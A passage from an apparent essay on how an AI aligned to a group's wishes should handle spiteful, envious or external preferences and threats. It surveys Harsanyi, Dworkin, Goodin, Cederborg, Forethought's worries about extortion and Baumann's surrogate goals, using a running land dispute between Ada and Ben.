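Changing the fallback doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Suppose everyone gets an equal share of resources to use as they like. If 1% of people are spiteful and can do 100 times as much harm with their share as others can do good with theirs, the spiteful people produce −1, the rest produce 0.99, and the total is again −0.01. If the AI leaves things as they are until everyone agrees to a change, one person who can't bear to see heretics go unpunished can block every improvement. Cederborg points out that if a majority decides, any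 solid majority could do whatever it liked to everyone else.

Gauthier's proviso would help here. The heretics would be better off if the fanatics didn't exist, so the fanatics' power to torture them couldn't count in the bargain. Equal shares would work too, as long as nobody could use their share to hurt others. Either way, somebody has to define harm and enforce the definition.

In *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* (2025), Cederborg argues that the trouble comes from the basic idea of an AI that does what a group wants. An individual, say Steve, is one person among billions, so he has almost no influence over which wishes about him the AI adopts. Cederborg would have the AI ignore a wish about Steve unless the wish shows concern for his well-being or Steve approves of the AI counting it.

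### Leaving some wishes out

Philosophers and economists had proposed leaving out certain wishes long before anyone applied the idea to AI. In *Morality and the Theory of Rational Behaviour* (1977), Harsanyi excluded sadism, envy, resentment and malice. He granted that these might be a person's true preferences, meaning their informed ones, so he didn't expect reflection to remove them. He excluded them because he thought utilitarianism rests on goodwill towards people, and goodwill towards Ben gives nobody a reason to help him hurt Ada.

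Ronald Dworkin, in *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977), draws a different distinction, between personal preferences about what one gets oneself and external preferences about what other people get. Suppose a town is choosing between a theatre and a swimming pool, and some people who never swim want the pool because they admire athletes. If the town counts their preference, the swimmers' own preferences get extra weight, and Dworkin thought this failed to treat people as equals.

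So even kind wishes can distort the result. Choosing the largest sum gave the strip to Ben, who values it at 3 to Ada's 1. But if Ada has three friends who each value her having it at 1, the total on her side rises to 4, and she gets the strip because she is popular. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng, in *Utility, informed preference, or happiness* (1999), would count the friends' wishes only so far as seeing Ada happy makes them happier, which avoids counting her gain several times. But the same reasoning would presumably count the pleasure a sadist gets from cruelty.

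Robert Goodin's *Laundering Preferences* (1986) defends filtering people's preferences before combining them, partly by arguing that people would often filter their own. Someone may have a mean wish and also wish not to act on it, or may be too ashamed to defend it in public. This argument comes close to idealised reflection. But Goodin also argues that we take account of people's preferences because we respect people, so we shouldn't count a preference for humiliating them. This second argument is a moral one, and it applies even to a bully who feels no shame.

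Another proposal is to count only self-regarding wants. Greaves and Lederman (2016), in *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-being*, explain that anyone who defines well-being as getting what one prefers has to do this, because a person may prefer to give money to charity without being better off for it. They call where to draw the line a "somewhat subtle matter". This restriction need not express disapproval of anything, since it only says what well-being is. It becomes a moral judgement when someone adds that a decision should depend on well-being alone.

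The proposals treat the wish for status very differently.

| What the proposal does | A fanatic's wish to punish heretics | Ben's wish to have more land than Ada | A runner's wish to win |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excludes malice and envy (Harsanyi) | Out | Out only if he begrudges Ada her land | Stays |
| Excludes external preferences (Dworkin) | Out | The part about Ada's holding is out | Hard to say |
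| Filters preferences (Goodin) | Out | Out if he would rather not have it | Stays unless she disowns it |
| Counts only self-regarding wants | Out | Depends on where the line is | Depends on where the line is |
| Lets people reject hostile wishes about themselves (Cederborg) | Out | Out unless Ada approves | Stays if her rivals accept the contest |

Dworkin's rule has the clearest effect on someone who subtracts *k* times the other person's holding from their own. The rule excludes the part about the other person, which sets *k* to zero. The neighbour's gift, which gave Ada more land but put her behind Ben, would then count as a gain to her, even if she says it isn't.

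Many people will think this is the right answer for a jealous sister. It is less attractive for the runner, because winning is part of what she wants for herself, and she can't win unless others lose. Dworkin recognised that personal and external preferences are sometimes too entangled to separate. A rule that excluded every wish involving a comparison would end many conflicts over status by not counting what people are competing for. Ben would still want more land than Ada, but his wish would no longer count.

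People can also exclude someone by simply refusing to deal with them, without making a moral judgement. The philosopher Gregory Kavka described an "Inequality Glutton", who wants more than others have. Morris (1988), in *The Relation between Self-Interest and Justice in Contractarian Ethics*, suspects that others would gain nothing by cooperating with such a person until he gave up that desire. Refusing works when people can find other partners, but Ada has only one brother to share the plot with.

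One could object that filtering brings in the moral opinions of whoever does it, which CEV was meant to avoid. Defenders can reply that every aggregation rule already contains moral judgements, such as giving each living person equal weight or counting a fanatic's wish to torture. They can add that the fanatic still has a say, since his wishes for food, company and freedom count as much as anyone's.

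I think this reply succeeds against the claim that counting everything is neutral. But anyone who makes it must accept that Harsanyi and Dworkin are making moral judgements, not reporting what reflection would find. Cederborg's argument differs slightly because he appeals to each person's interest in not being a target. He admits that this won't persuade someone who wants everyone to suffer, or someone who doesn't care which AI gets built.

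### Threats

A threat can do as much damage as spite, even if nobody wants anyone to suffer. Suppose Ada owns the strip, which is worth £1,000 to her and £3,000 to Ben. Nash's rule sets the price at £2,000, so each gains £1,000. Ben then threatens to cut down her apple trees if they don't reach a deal. The trees are worth £1,500 to Ada, and cutting them down would cost Ben £100.

| | Without the threat | With the threat |
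|---|---|---|
| Ada's fallback | £1,000 | −£500 |
| Ben's fallback | £0 | −£100 |
| Total to share if they agree | £3,000 | £3,000 |
| Gain to each from agreeing | £1,000 | £1,800 |
| Price Ben pays | £2,000 | £1,300 |

If the threat counts, Ben saves £700 without having to carry it out. Harsanyi used such a "threat point" as the fallback for bargaining, and Gauthier rejected it for the same reason he rejected Buchanan's fallback.

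None of the filters on wishes would stop Ben from making his threat. He wants the strip at a low price, which is an ordinary self-regarding want. He doesn't want the trees to come down, and would rather not spend the £100. Better reasoning might not stop him either, since he could correctly conclude that the threat will work.

Forethought worries that extortion could undo much of the benefit of moral trade. For example, Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, so she threatens to mistreat many of them unless he gives her resources. After a trade, both people can think the world is no worse for it, but after a threat, Bob will probably think the world is worse than if Alice had never been in it, whether or not he pays. Forethought makes the same comparison as Gauthier, but uses it to explain what is wrong with threats, not to set a fallback point.

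Threats do the most damage when people carry them out. Forethought notes that harm may take fewer resources to produce than enough good to offset it, and that some moral views give bad things more weight than good ones. Suppose people spend 1% of all resources on carrying out threats and the rest well, and each unit spent on threats does 100 times as much harm as a well-spent unit does good. The total is 0.99 − 1 = −0.01, as with the random dictator, but this time nobody wanted the harm for its own sake. If people always give in, no animals suffer, but resources still pass to whoever is most willing to make threats. Forethought suspects that people with the right moral views will be less willing to make them than others.

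The obvious remedy is a law against threats, but Forethought isn't sure that everyone would agree to one or that it would last. People who expect to profit from threats have a reason to vote against it. Advanced AI might make contracts impossible to break, which would help honest traders trust each other. But such contracts could also help Alice threaten Bob, because he is more likely to pay if he knows that she can't back down.

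Forethought also cites Tobias Baumann's *Using Surrogate Goals to Deflect Threats* (2018). Baumann suggests giving an AI an extra goal that is unimportant to everyone else, such as preventing the creation of platinum spheres of one exact size. If the AI cares about this as much as about its original goals, an extortionist can threaten to make a sphere instead of threatening to hurt somebody, and carrying out that threat would do almost no harm. The AI may still give in, so surrogate goals protect victims better than they protect resources. The extortionist also has to believe that the AI cares about the spheres.

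Forethought says that there is little public writing on threats, partly because learning about them can make them more likely, and that its authors haven't studied the subject closely. It still concludes that we should try hard to prevent threats that destroy value, even if this means giving up other things we value.

A ban on threats would also need a definition of a threat. *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty* includes a plan to forbid the parliament's delegates from using blackmail, but doesn't fully specify what counts as blackmail. Threatening to cut down Ada's trees is an easy case. But suppose Ben says he will stop her from crossing his land to reach the road unless she sells him the strip. This is a threat to take something from her if she already has a right of way. Otherwise, he is offering her something new on demanding terms. They would have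 to settle who has which rights before they could tell whether he was threatening her.
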